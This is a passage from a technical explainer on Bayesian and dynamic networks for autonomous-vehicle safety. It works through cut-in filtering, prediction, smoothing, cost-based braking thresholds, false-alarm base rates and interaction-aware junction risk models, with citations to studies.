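The first factor in each term of the sum is the transition model, and the second is the old belief. The sum runs over every state the car could have been in one step earlier. A car can be cutting in now because it was already doing so or because its driver has just begun, and the sum includes both cases.

The second step, the update, brings in the new reading $y_t$:

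$$P(X_t\mid y_{1:t})=\frac{P(y_t\mid X_t)\,P(X_t\mid y_{1:t-1})}{P(y_t\mid y_{1:t-1})}$$

The numerator multiplies the sensor model by the prediction. This is Bayes' theorem again, with the prediction as the prior. The denominator is the total probability of the reading, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one. The result becomes the old belief in the next step's calculation.

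The denominator is also the probability of the new reading under the model, given the earlier readings. Murphy notes that multiplying the denominators from all the time steps gives the probability of the entire series of readings, so engineers can compare two models of the same traffic with almost no extra computation.

### A cut-in by hand

Suppose the hidden variable has two values, "cutting in" and "keeping lane", and the only sensor reading is whether the car's lateral speed is high or low. The numbers here are illustrative. The starting probability of cutting in is 0.02. From one step to the next, a cut-in continues with probability 0.95, and a driver who is keeping lane begins one with probability 0.02. The sensor reports a high lateral speed with probability 0.7 if the car is cutting in and 0.1 if it is not.

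The prediction for the first step is 0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0386. Then the sensor reports a high speed. The weight for cutting in is 0.0386 × 0.7 = 0.0270, and the weight for keeping lane is 0.9614 × 0.1 = 0.0961. Dividing the first weight by the sum of the two gives 0.22. Two more high readings continue the calculation:

| Reading | Predicted probability of cutting in | Weight for cutting in | Weight for keeping lane | Updated probability |
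|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. High | 3.9% | 0.0270 | 0.0961 | 22% |
| 2. High | 22.4% | 0.1568 | 0.0776 | 67% |
| 3. High | 64.2% | 0.4495 | 0.0358 | 93% |

A static network that starts from 2 per cent each time gets 0.014 / (0.014 + 0.098), or 12.5 per cent, after each of the three readings, because it carries nothing over from one reading to the next. The dynamic network's probability is already higher after the first reading, because its prediction step allows for the chance that the driver has just begun.

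Now suppose one high reading is followed by two low ones. A low reading has probability 0.3 if the car is cutting in and 0.9 if it is keeping lane, so each one favours lane keeping by three to one. The probability of a cut-in falls from 22 per cent to 9 and then to 4. The effect of a single noisy reading fades within two steps without a special rule for discarding it, but the effect of an error that lasted several frames would not.

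The sum of the two weights in each row is the denominator from the update formula. The product of the three sums is 0.014, the probability of three high readings in a row under this model. Under a model in which the car never leaves its lane, that probability would be 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, so the readings are 14 times as likely under the first model.

The update needs the probability of the reading given the state, but a trained classifier usually returns the probability of the state given the reading. Kılınç, Kleikamp and Viti (2026), in *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty*, convert the classifier's output by dividing each class's probability by that class's share of the training data. If 2 per cent of the training cases were cut-ins, a good classifier would put the probability of a cut-in at 12.5 per cent after a high reading, as the static network did. Dividing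 gives 0.125 / 0.02 = 6.25 for cutting in and 0.875 / 0.98 = 0.89 for keeping lane. Their ratio is seven to one, the same as 0.7 to 0.1 in the sensor model. Entering 0.125 and 0.875 without dividing would count the rarity of cut-ins twice, and a high lateral speed would then lower the probability of a cut-in.

### More than one hidden variable

The same two steps work when the belief state covers several hidden variables. Hamlet and Crane (2015), in *Joint Belief and Intent Prediction for Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated a car waiting at a stop sign while the ego vehicle approached at about 48 km/h with the right of way. Every 0.1 seconds, their filter estimated which way the other driver meant to turn and where that driver thought the ego vehicle was, if they had seen it. The ego vehicle braked when the other driver probably intended to turn left and wrongly thought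 the road was clear.

Such a rule needs the joint probability of the two conditions. If a left turn has probability 0.6 and an unaware driver has probability 0.5, the probability of both could be anything from 0.1 to 0.5. A filter that reported only the two separate probabilities would not provide enough information to determine the joint probability.

Hamlet and Crane approximated the belief state with random samples because exact calculation was impractical for their mix of continuous and discrete variables. In 1,000 simulated runs, the other car would have cut off the ego vehicle 417 times, and the filter recognised every case. It also raised false alarms for 13 of the 347 drivers who yielded, because those 13 noticed the ego vehicle at the last second and braked. The simulated drivers appear to have followed the same behavioural model that the filter assumed, and real drivers will follow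 it less closely.

### Noise suppression against delay

The transition model determines how much weight the old belief has relative to a new reading. Suppose a car has been keeping its lane for a long time, with only low readings. Then its driver starts to cut in, and every reading from that point is high. The table gives the probability of a cut-in for three transition models with the same sensor.

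| Transition model | Before the change | 1st high reading | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak persistence (continues 0.80, begins 0.10) | 5% | 52% | 86% | 94% | 96% |
| The worked example (continues 0.95, begins 0.02) | 1% | 17% | 61% | 91% | 98% |
| Strong persistence (continues 0.99, begins 0.002) | 0.1% | 2% | 14% | 53% | 89% |

If the first high reading was only noise, the strongly persistent model handles it best, because its probability barely moves, while the weakly persistent model's jumps to 52 per cent. If the driver really is cutting in, the ranking is reversed, because the weakly persistent model passes 80 per cent at the second high reading and the strongly persistent one only at the fourth. With steps of 100 milliseconds, as in the cut-in model by Talluri and colleagues, the strongly persistent model gets there 0.2 seconds later. In the motorway example, the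 gap shrinks by 1.7 metres in that time.

Strong persistence also makes the filter slow to respond when a driver changes their mind. After a long run of high readings, three low ones bring the probability down to 30 per cent in the worked example, but only to 69 per cent with strong persistence. The ego vehicle might keep braking for a car that has already returned to its lane.

No setting of the transition model avoids this trade-off, because a stray measurement and the start of a real cut-in look the same at the first high reading. More informative readings help. Suppose the sensor reports high speed with probability 0.9 during a cut-in and 0.05 otherwise. With strong persistence, the first three high readings give cut-in probabilities of 4, 43 and 93 per cent. A single stray reading still has little effect, and the response to a real cut-in is about as quick as in the worked example.

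The same trade-off occurs outside driving. In *Post-processing of EEG-based Auditory Attention Decoding Decisions via Hidden Markov Models*, Heintz, Francart and Bertrand (2025) used the same recursion to infer from brain signals which of several speakers a person is listening to. People usually stay with one conversation for minutes, so the researchers set a low probability of switching. In real time, this smooths the noisy decisions but adds a slight delay.

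Kılınç and colleagues measured the benefit of filtering on motorway traffic filmed by drones. Their hidden variable had three values: keep lane, change left and change right. They took the transition probabilities from the data and compared their filter with a classifier that received the last 0.4 seconds of readings all at once. With the filter, the predicted manoeuvre flipped roughly a third less often, and accuracy was similar. Extending the filter's memory from nothing to the whole recording reduced the flips further and lowered the better version's accuracy by less than 1 per cent. That is a good trade-off, though drone footage taken in sunshine is probably less noisy than data from a car's own sensors, and the size of the benefit depends on the noise.

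### Running the model forward

Prediction repeats the first filtering step and leaves out the second, since there are no readings from the future. Only the transition model matters. After the three high readings, the probability of cutting in is 93 per cent. One step later it is 0.926 × 0.95 + 0.074 × 0.02, or 88 per cent, and further steps give:

| Steps ahead | After three high readings | After one high and two low |
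|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93% | 4% |
| 5 | 73% | 11% |
| 10 | 60% | 17% |
| 20 | 44% | 23% |
| 50 | 30% | 28% |

The forecast spreads out because at each step some drivers who were cutting in will have finished and some who were keeping lane will have begun, and there is no new reading to show which has happened. Here the forecast's distance from its final value shrinks by 7 per cent per step, so it halves about every ten steps, or every second if a step lasts 100 milliseconds. After fifty steps the two forecasts are almost the same, although they started from opposite conclusions.

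Both approach 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.05), about 29 per cent. This is the stationary distribution, the share of time a car would spend cutting in if the transition model ran forever. Russell and Norvig warn that predictions of the actual state fail when they look further ahead than a small fraction of the time the forecast takes to settle. The more random the transitions, the sooner prediction fails. In their example, a security guard infers the weather from whether the director arrives with an umbrella. After two days with an umbrella, the probability of rain is 88 per cent, but the forecast for three days later is only 52 per cent.

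The stationary distribution is also a useful check on the model. No real driver spends 29 per cent of the time cutting in. The figure is high because a probability of 0.02 per step, at ten steps a second, means a new cut-in after about every five seconds of lane keeping. One cut-in every five minutes would be about 0.0003 per step, which would lower the long-run share to 0.7 per cent. However, after a long run of low readings, the filter would then need five high readings, rather than three, to bring the probability of a cut-in to about 90 per cent.

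Uncertainty about continuous quantities also grows as the filter predicts further ahead. Suppose the filter estimates a car's lateral offset to within 0.10 metres and its lateral speed to within 0.20 metres per second, with independent errors. If the speed stays constant, the error in the predicted offset is 0.22 metres after one second and 0.61 metres after three. Unknown changes in acceleration make the error grow faster, and in the Daimler equations it has no upper limit.

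Talluri and colleagues also use a simpler forecast. They divide the remaining lateral distance by the lateral speed to get the crossing time, then extrapolate both cars to that time. A car 0.30 metres from the marking that drifts at 0.50 metres per second would reach it in 0.6 seconds, by which time the gap in the motorway example would have shrunk from 25 metres to 20. This method is quick and easy to check, but it gives only a single estimate of the crossing time. If the lateral speed could be 0.2 metres per second higher or lower, the car could cross after anything from 0.4 to 1.0 seconds.

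For a car that has to keep the space ahead of it free, the probability that another driver will begin a cut-in at some point in the next ten steps is more relevant than the probability that the driver will be cutting in exactly ten steps from now. Suppose the other car is certainly keeping its lane now. The first probability is $1-0.98^{10}$, or 18 per cent. The second is only 15 per cent, because some of the cut-ins that begin will already be over by the tenth step.

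Kılınç and colleagues avoid the problem by building the forecast into the hidden variable. Their "change left" state means that the car will change to the left within a set number of seconds, so ordinary filtering gives a forecast. The model can also use signs that a fixed transition table leaves out, such as a slow vehicle ahead. Accuracy still fell for longer forecasts. On a test set in which half the cases were lane changes, their better version was 99.5 per cent accurate for one second ahead and 89.2 per cent for six.

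Prediction also keeps the belief up to date when readings are missing. In one of their tests, all readings of the car and its neighbours disappeared in bursts. A version without memory was right about 65 per cent of the time, and one with at least 3.2 seconds of memory was right about 85 per cent of the time.

### Correcting the past

Smoothing combines the filtered belief about an earlier moment with the readings that came afterwards. In the worked example, the filtered probability of a cut-in at the first step was 22 per cent, or odds of 0.28 to 1. The two later high readings have a joint probability of 0.446 if the car was cutting in at the first step and 0.020 if it was not, a ratio of about 22. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives 6.2 to 1, or a smoothed probability of 86 per cent.

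| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, at the time | 22% | 67% | 93% |
| Smoothing, after all three readings | 86% | 92% | 93% |

If the two later readings had been low, smoothing would have lowered the first figure from 22 to 5 per cent. An algorithm can compute all the smoothed values together by going through the readings once forwards and once backwards.

A system could use fixed-lag smoothing, waiting for one more reading before it settles each estimate. After the second high reading, this gives 63 per cent for the first step, but the filter already gives 67 per cent for the present, so the delay doesn't help a braking decision. With recorded drives, smoothing can establish when a lane change began, and it helps in learning the transition and sensor models. Russell and Norvig warn that learning from filtered estimates, which don't use later readings, may not converge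 to the correct model.

### Why the most probable sequence can mislead

The Viterbi algorithm finds the most probable sequence of states. It works like filtering, except that it keeps only the most probable route into each state instead of adding up the probabilities of all the routes. It also has to store that route, so its memory use grows with the length of the drive.

Replacing the sum with a maximum can change the conclusion. Take the same network and the readings low, high, high. Four histories account for nearly all of the probability:

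| Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping lane | Keeping lane | Keeping lane | 36% |
| Keeping lane | Cutting in | Cutting in | 35% |
| Cutting in | Cutting in | Cutting in | 22% |
| Keeping lane | Keeping lane | Cutting in | 5% |

In the most probable single history, the car never left its lane, so a braking system that acted on that history would treat the car as harmless. But the other three histories all end with the car cutting in, and filtering adds their probabilities to get 63 per cent. They differ only in when the cut-in began, which hardly matters to a driver about to lose the space ahead.

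The sequence that the Viterbi algorithm finds also has no measure of confidence for each moment, so Heintz and colleagues concentrate on filtering and smoothing. The algorithm was still accurate in their tests, and it suits problems where the whole sequence is the answer, such as finding the sentence that best explains a series of sounds or dividing a recorded drive into manoeuvres.

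## How does a probability become a decision to warn or brake?

Filtering might give the ego vehicle a 63 per cent probability that the other car is cutting in. The designers then need a rule for deciding whether to warn the driver or brake. They can have the vehicle compare the probability with a fixed threshold, weigh how bad each possible mistake would be, or plan ahead for the readings still to come.

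### A threshold for recognition

The Daimler network recognises a manoeuvre at a time step when the manoeuvre's probability exceeds 65 per cent. According to Weidl and colleagues, Kasper derived this threshold empirically in a 2013 doctoral thesis by comparing recognised manoeuvres with true ones and examining how often false positives occurred. The group left the recordings used for this out of its later evaluation. In the worked example, the network would recognise the cut-in at the second high reading, which gave a probability of 67 per cent.

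A braking rule needs the probability of a hazard, which depends on both how likely the other driver is to cut in and how much room remains. Suppose a cut-in has a probability of 67 per cent. If the other car is 25 metres ahead and much slower, nine out of ten such cut-ins might lead to a collision unless someone brakes, so the probability of a hazard is 60 per cent. If the car is 100 metres ahead, one cut-in out of a hundred might lead to a collision, so the probability of a hazard is 0.7 per cent.

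### The cost of a mistake

Let $p$ be the probability of a hazard, $C_{\text{false}}$ the cost of acting when there is none, and $C_{\text{miss}}$ the cost of failing to act when there is one. If correct decisions cost nothing, acting has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}$ and doing nothing has an expected cost of $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$. Acting is cheaper when $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}<p\,C_{\text{miss}}$, which rearranges to

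$$p>\frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}}+C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If a missed hazard is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1 per cent. Kasper's threshold of 65 per cent would be optimal only if a false alarm were 1.9 times as bad as a missed hazard, which is absurd when the hazard is a collision. That threshold is reasonable for identifying manoeuvres, but a car that waited for it before every emergency intervention would often brake too late.

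The formula assumes that the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that hazards given a probability of 1 per cent occur about once in a hundred cases. It also assumes that acting in time prevents all the harm from the hazard. If braking prevents only half of it, the benefit halves and the threshold doubles to about 2 per cent.

The harm from a false alarm also varies with the situation. ISO 21448, an international standard on hazards that arise even when a system works as designed, treats unintended braking as a hazard because it can cause a collision from behind. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) explains how the standard breaks such harm down into exposure, controllability and severity. For false braking, these would be whether another vehicle is close behind, whether its driver can still react, and how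 bad the impact would be. If a lorry following closely makes false braking ten times as harmful, the threshold in the example rises from 1 to 9 per cent.

### From a warning to full braking

A car has options between full braking and no braking, and each action has its own losses. The table uses made-up losses on a scale where an unprevented collision is 100.

| Action | Cost if there is no hazard | Cost if there is a hazard | Cheapest when the hazard probability is |
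|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 | below 0.5% |
| Warn the driver | 0.2 | 60 | 0.5% to 4.9% |
| Brake partially | 2 | 25 | 4.9% to 28.6% |
| Brake fully | 10 | 5 | above 28.6% |

The thresholds in the last column follow from the costs. For example, a warning has an expected cost of 0.2 + 59.8$p$ and partial braking has one of 2 + 23$p$, so the two are equal when $p$ is 4.9 per cent. Mild actions have low thresholds because they cost little when they are unnecessary. Preparing the brakes without slowing the car costs even less than a warning, so it can begin earlier.

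Production cars have braked in stages for years, but based on thresholds for time-to-collision instead of probability. *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (Betschinske and Peters, 2025) presents a simplified emergency-braking system with thresholds based on PRE-SAFE, a commercial system from 2009. The simplified system brakes partially when the time-to-collision falls below 1.6 seconds and fully when it falls below 0.6 seconds. At the closing speed in the motorway example, those times correspond to gaps of 13 and 5 metres.

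Some systems also delay braking while the driver could still avoid a collision by steering. This avoids braking for drivers who are about to swerve anyway, but leaves less distance to stop. *Analyzing the performance of a V2X-enhanced braking system in real-world crash situations* (2025) simulates braking in crashes from GIDAS, a German accident database. It lists this delay among the reasons a brake can activate too late to prevent the crash.

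### Putting the decision into the graph

A decision network, also called an influence diagram, includes the choice of action in the model. *A Method for Using Belief Networks as Influence Diagrams* (2013) defines it as a Bayesian network with added decision nodes and a value node. For the cut-in, the decision node would list the four actions in the table. The value node would hold the eight costs, with arrows from the decision and hazard nodes. After each update, the software calculates each action's expected cost and selects the action with the lowest. The same paper shows that ordinary Bayesian-network algorithms can do this calculation.

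With only those two parents, the value node reproduces the thresholds in the table. The graph becomes more useful when how bad each outcome is also depends on other uncertain facts. For example, an arrow from a "vehicle close behind" node to the value node would raise the threshold for full braking when a vehicle is probably close behind, without a separate rule.

Iberraken and Adouane (2023) survey several such systems in *Safety of autonomous vehicles*. The 1995 BATmobile used a dynamic decision network, which has actions and utilities in every time slice. A later system by Schubert recommended lane changes to the driver. Its upper level assessed the danger in each lane from the deceleration needed to keep a safe time gap, and its lower level had one decision node for the sideways manoeuvre. Schubert set the utility of every combination of traffic situation and manoeuvre by hand. Such values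 matter because doubling the penalty for a missed hazard roughly halves the probability threshold for acting, and no sensor reading can show that the chosen penalty was wrong.

In 2019, Iberraken, Adouane and Denis developed a decision-network system for highway driving that uses a sequence of networks and several complementary measures of threat. The system first selects a manoeuvre, then checks its risk while the car carries it out, and proposes an evasive action if the situation becomes dangerous. Iberraken and Adouane acknowledge that the evasive decisions were limited to a constant speed and a path fixed in advance. The results therefore support the idea of rechecking a manoeuvre, but provide little evidence about when to brake.

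### Is it worth waiting for another reading?

Choosing the action with the minimum expected cost at a single moment ignores the option of waiting for another reading. After the first high reading in the worked example, the probability of a cut-in was 22 per cent. Another reading 0.1 seconds later would change it to either 67 or 9 per cent. In that time, the gap in the motorway example shrinks by 0.8 metres. Waiting adds little risk when there is plenty of room, but it could cause a crash if the car is already at the last moment when braking can prevent one.

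A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, includes this trade-off. It adds actions and rewards to the dynamic network. Solving it means finding the policy, a rule that assigns an action to each belief state, that gives the highest expected total reward over future steps. The calculation has to cover the readings that might arrive after each action and what the car would do next. With four actions and two possible readings, each step multiplies the number of branches by eight, so looking ahead ten steps produces more than a billion.

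Because of this exponential growth, practical systems use approximations. Some compute a policy in advance for every possible belief, which restricts them to small problems, while others search only from the current belief as the car drives. Iberraken and Adouane describe a system for lane changes in cities that keeps the problem small by first reducing the traffic scene to whether a lane change is possible and whether it is worthwhile. The POMDP then decides from those two answers.

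Waiting to brake can be dangerous even when the hazard is certain, because the stopping distance is uncertain. *Real-Time GPU-Accelerated Monte Carlo Evaluation of Safety-Critical AEB Systems Under Uncertainty* (2026) simulates 12,000 stops from about 108 km/h with a commanded deceleration of 6 metres per second squared. The average stopping distance is 79.2 metres, but a car that starts braking at that distance from an obstacle has a 47 per cent probability of hitting it. To reduce the risk to 1 per cent, the car has to start braking 31.9 metres earlier, when the time-to-collision is about 3.7 seconds.

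### Why most alarms can be false

Hazards are rare, and this limits how much an alarm can prove. Suppose that one decision window in 10,000 contains a hazard, and that a detector raises an alarm in 95 per cent of hazardous windows and 1 per cent of harmless ones. Among a million windows there are 100 hazards, of which it detects 95. The other 999,900 windows produce 9,999 false alarms. The probability that an alarm is genuine is therefore

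$$P(\text{hazard}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{95}{95+9{,}999}=0.94\%$$

Although the detector classifies 99 per cent of all windows correctly, more than 99 per cent of its alarms are false. At 20 windows per second, it would produce 720 false detections per hour of driving. Many would fall in consecutive windows and merge into a single alarm, but the driver would still switch the system off.

A Bayesian network with the correct prior accounts for this. After such an alarm, it would give a hazard probability of 0.94 per cent, just below the 1/101 threshold for acting when a missed hazard is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. If each false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm and each missed hazard as 100, acting on every alarm causes 9,999 units of harm and prevents at most 9,500. On those assumptions, the car would again do slightly better to ignore the detector.

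Tests can overstate a classifier's precision, the share of its positive classifications that are correct, when hazards or manoeuvres are much more common in the test than on the road. Weidl and colleagues' dynamic classifier had a precision of 92 per cent on 336 recorded sequences, of which 236 contained a lane change. The same classifier would have a lower precision in everyday driving, where lane keeping takes up nearly all the time.

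If errors were independent, requiring two alarms in a row would reduce the false positive rate from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent and the detection rate from 95 to 90 per cent, so nearly half of the alarms would be genuine. But an error that lasts for several frames, such as one caused by a worn lane marking, would still produce two alarms in a row.

Low false-alarm rates are nevertheless achievable. *Scaling Learning-based AEB with Massive Unlabeled Data* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) describes an emergency-braking system from the carmaker Li Auto, a neural network that calculates a risk score 20 times a second and triggers above a fixed threshold. During the first 10 million kilometres, the system recorded its decisions without braking, and company experts reviewed every one. They judged more than 100 activations correct for each false one. With the hazard and detection rates assumed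 above, that ratio would require a false-positive rate of about one in a million windows.

The training data also had a base-rate problem. About 20 per cent of the labelled windows required braking, far more than in normal driving, and a model trained only on them braked unnecessarily more often than the company's existing rules. The problem was corrected by adding large amounts of ordinary driving data and a check that discarded supposed hazards if the time-to-collision exceeded 10 seconds. In simulation, the improved model scored 67.8 out of 100 for avoiding or softening collisions, against 47.5 for the rules, and 97.7 against 96.2 for avoiding needless braking. Once the cars could brake, they drove 35 per cent farther per accident than with the rules alone, over more than a billion kilometres. These results are strong, but they come from the manufacturer, and the 100-to-1 ratio excludes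 hazards the system missed.

### Nuisance braking

An example in ISO 21448 requires that unintended braking by an emergency system be no more likely than rear-end collisions caused by human drivers. Betschinske and colleagues point out that this limit is conservative in one respect, because most needless braking does not lead to a collision. A designer can always meet such a limit by raising the probability threshold for braking, but the system will then miss more hazards.

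*Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) tested an emergency braking system in simulations. In crossing traffic, the system braked needlessly in 799 of 71,497 harmless trials (1.1 per cent) but failed to brake in 24 per cent of the collisions it could have avoided. The designers accept this because the system is a last-resort backup, and the main driving system should already have dealt with crossing vehicles that are visible for longer. When the vehicle ahead braked, the system missed only 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions. However, this test included just 18 harmless trials, and the system braked in four of them, so its rate of needless braking in this situation is practically unknown.

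A more sensitive setting has the opposite problem. *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026) reports an early configuration that triggered at least a second before impact in 38 of 41 simulated frontal collisions, but also in 29 of 46 runs without any incident. Most of these false alarms came from parked cars. When a parked car is viewed at an angle, the rectangle the software draws around it extends beyond its wheels and into the ego vehicle's path. Changing how false alarms are weighed against missed collisions cannot correct this geometric error. The competition the system was built for also did not count being hit from behind as the braking car's fault, so its scoring rewarded cautious braking and largely ignored the harm that ISO 21448 is concerned with.

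The same threshold can work well by day and badly at night. *Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026) uses a camera to confirm obstacles that the radar has detected. A threshold of 0.080 gives a better balance between missed obstacles and false confirmations, but the paper uses 0.025 because missing an obstacle is worse than confirming a false one. At 0.025, the system confirms 99.4 per cent of real obstacles. About 77 per cent of its confirmations are correct by day, but only 27 per cent are correct in the evening, because of street lights and reflections. Part of this difference could also come from a smaller share of real obstacles in the evening recordings.

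### Thresholds that adapt

The threshold could vary with conditions and the driver. Kalantari, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025) argue in *How Much Is Too Much?* that fixed thresholds cause both false alarms and missed risks. They analysed 7,163 trips by 39 Belgian drivers. Their method processes driving data in five-second windows and adjusts the limit above which close following or harsh manoeuvres count as risky. It then combines the calibrated probabilities from three models.

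The final decision thresholds were 0.5 for harsh manoeuvres and about 0.46 for close following. Kalantari and colleagues chose them to maximise a combination of accuracy and the F1 score, which balances precision against the share of risky moments detected. Neither measure accounts for the harm a crash causes, so these thresholds may suit feedback on driving style but would be far too high for emergency braking. The evidence for adaptation is also indirect, because the adjustable limit helps to define the labels the models must predict. A high score therefore doesn't show that drivers would receive better warnings.

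A threshold based on expected cost can adapt more transparently, because changes in driving conditions change entries in the cost table, which in turn change the threshold. A wet road makes late braking less effective, a vehicle close behind makes unnecessary braking more dangerous, and a distracted driver makes a warning less likely to help. Adapting to a driver's habits is riskier, because the system could learn to warn later if the driver always follows too closely.

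### Which alarms count as false?

All these rates depend on how evaluators define an unnecessary alarm. Sapundzhi (2026) tested a collision-warning prototype on 2,844 video sequences, most of them near misses without a crash. The automatic benchmark counted a warning as false whenever no crash followed, even if it correctly warned of a near miss. It put the false-alarm rate at 76 to 83 per cent, which Sapundzhi rejects as unreliable. A separate manual review of 113 scenarios found only five nuisance alerts, all during close overtaking on highways. Neither result gives a false-alarm rate per hour of driving, so the true rate remains unknown.

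Betschinske and Peters distinguish three meanings of a "required" intervention in the literature. An intervention can be required because the driver would want it, because the situation is dangerous by some objective measure, or because a collision would have happened without it. If a car drifts to within a few centimetres of the ego vehicle and then returns to its lane, braking would probably be required under the first two definitions but not under the third.

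They used the third definition to classify the activations of their simplified system on traffic filmed by drones. Of 204 usable activations, 168 were false, because no collision would have occurred if the driver had carried on without braking. Three engineers who watched replays gave identical overall ratings in 73 per cent of cases. In 15 cases, at least one of them did not fully accept the verdict "false". In all 15, a car had passed a pedestrian, cyclist or other road user very closely. The method deliberately counts such cases as false to avoid missing needless braking.

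The definition also affects the cost threshold, because $p$ has to be the probability of the same event whose cost is $C_{\text{miss}}$. Suppose one near miss in fifty would become a collision if nobody reacted. A network trained on near misses might then return 50 per cent when the probability of a collision is only 1 per cent. Comparing that 50 per cent with a threshold based on the cost of collisions would make the car brake far too often.

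## How are other road users and the surrounding traffic modelled?

At a crossroads, a network cannot model one neighbouring car in isolation, because each driver reacts to the others. The number of possible combinations of intentions also grows exponentially with the number of cars. Five cars that can each take three routes and either wait or go have 7,776 combinations. Schulz, Hubmann and colleagues (2018) model every car in the scene in *Interaction-Aware Probabilistic Behavior Prediction in Urban Environments* and acknowledge this exponential growth.

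Treating the cars as independent cuts the 7,776 combinations to 30 probabilities, but it gives poor estimates in ordinary scenes. *Modelling Dynamic Scenes at Unsignalised Road Intersections* (Lefèvre, Laugier and colleagues, 2011) describes a car pulling away from a stop sign while another approaches fast on the main road from the right. Traffic drives on the right, so the two paths cross if the first car turns left but not if it turns right. Its position and speed fit both turns equally well. A model that treats the cars as independent therefore puts the chance of a conflict at about one half and warns both drivers, although anyone watching would assume that the first driver has seen the fast car and is turning right.

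A hypothetical example shows how much the missing information matters. If left and right turns are equally likely beforehand, and 90 per cent of drivers turning right would pull away at that moment but only 5 per cent of those turning left would, then the probability that a driver who pulls away is turning left is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.90), or about 5 per cent.

Lefèvre and colleagues argue that a model that assumes drivers obey the traffic rules can still estimate a high risk when neither turn is allowed, for example because the fast car comes from the left, since the rules then no longer make either turn more likely. If the driver in the original scene turns left after all, the car's heading soon shows this, but by then the car is already in the junction. The model therefore avoids a common false alarm but warns later about the few drivers who do pull out.

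### Pairs of cars or the whole scene

One compromise is to model cars in pairs. *A survey on motion prediction and risk assessment for intelligent vehicles* (Lefèvre, Vasquez and Laugier, 2014) describes coupled hidden Markov models, which link the states of two road users over time. The number of pairs grows quadratically, from 10 for five cars to 45 for ten. This is much slower than the growth in joint combinations, but Lefèvre et al. still consider it unmanageable in complex traffic.

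Some models let the surrounding traffic influence the car of interest but not the other way round. This suits a driver following another car, since the one in front seldom reacts to the one behind, but it suits merging less well because both drivers may adjust. Another model in the survey builds its pairs from priority rules, such as "vehicles on a smaller road yield to vehicles on the main road".

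In whole-scene models, each driver responds to a description of the current situation, including the positions and speeds of all the cars, rather than to each other driver separately. The 2011 model needs only one variable per car for the intention to yield to anyone or anything. For five cars, that means five variables instead of the 20 needed to represent each driver's intention towards every other driver.

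### Comparing intention with expectation

*Intention-Aware Risk Estimation for General Traffic Situations, and Application to Intersection Safety* (Lefèvre, Laugier and Ibañez-Guzmán, 2013) developed this idea into a dynamic network for junctions without traffic lights. Every car has four groups of variables in each time slice.

| Variables | Symbol | Content at a junction |
|---|---|---|
| Intended manoeuvre | $I$ | The driver's route, and whether the driver means to stop or go |
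| Expected manoeuvre | $E$ | Whether the driver ought to stop or go |
| Physical state | $\Phi$ | True position, heading and speed |
| Measurement | $Z$ | Measured position, heading and speed |

"Go" means that the driver slows down only for the shape of the road, and "stop" means that the driver also slows down enough to stop at the junction. For each new slice, car $n$ contributes four factors to the joint distribution:

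$$P(E_t^n\mid I_{t-1},\Phi_{t-1})\,P(I_t^n\mid \Phi_{t-1}^n,I_{t-1}^n,E_t^n)\,P(\Phi_t^n\mid \Phi_{t-1}^n,I_{t-1}^n,I_t^n)\,P(Z_t^n\mid \Phi_t^n)$$

Symbols without the superscript $n$ refer to all cars, so the other cars enter the model only through the first factor. The other cars affect what the driver ought to do, which affects what the driver intends and therefore how the car moves.

To calculate the expectation at a give-way line, the software estimates when the car and every car with priority will reach the junction at their present speeds. It then finds the first priority car due to arrive after the car that must give way. A statistical model of the gaps that drivers accept gives the probability that the time between these two arrivals is too short. For example, if the car will arrive in 2 seconds and the priority cars in 1, 5 and 9 seconds, the gap is 3 seconds. If 80 per cent of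 drivers would refuse that gap, the probability that the car ought to stop is 0.8. At a stop sign, this probability is 1 until the car reaches the line, and the gap calculation applies after that.

The intention depends on the driver's previous intention and the current expectation. If the two agree, the driver complies with probability 0.9. If they disagree, "stop" and "go" are equally likely. The car's speed provides evidence about the intention, because the model contains typical speed profiles for both intentions. A car still doing 50 km/h at 20 metres from a stop line would have to brake at 4.8 metres per second squared to stop there. Few drivers plan to brake that hard, so this speed makes "go" more likely.

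The risk is the probability that intention and expectation differ, given all measurements so far:

$$P(I_t^n\neq E_t^n\mid Z_{0:t})$$

At a junction, only one kind of mismatch counts as dangerous, and the system raises an alarm if its probability exceeds a threshold $\lambda$ for at least one car:

$$P(I_t^n=\text{go},\,E_t^n=\text{stop}\mid Z_{0:t})>\lambda$$

Lefèvre and colleagues set the alarm threshold $\lambda$ to 0.3 after analysing precision and recall. For a driver who certainly ought to stop, the transition probabilities alone give "go" a long-run probability of 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5), or 17 per cent, before speed is taken into account. Readings that favour "go" by slightly more than two to one are then enough to trigger an alarm. Real drivers presumably ignore priority far less often than one time in six, so the computed probability is better read as a score than as the frequency of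 violations. The researchers set the compliance probability by hand and say that it should ideally come from data.

The researchers set the probability that a driver keeps the same route from one step to the next at 0.9, to represent that drivers rarely change their minds. But at ten updates a second, this implies a change of route about once a second.

The method avoids predicting trajectories, which is the most computationally demanding part of most alternatives. For example, a trajectory method that considers 30 possible paths for each car has to check 900 pairs of paths for two cars, and 9,000 for five cars, which form ten pairs. This method instead compares intention with expectation, which requires only the current belief state. It still forecasts arrival times by assuming constant speed, but this produces only one number per car. With 400 random samples representing the belief about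 two cars, the unoptimised program ran ten times a second on a dual-core PC.

### Simulated collisions and real cars

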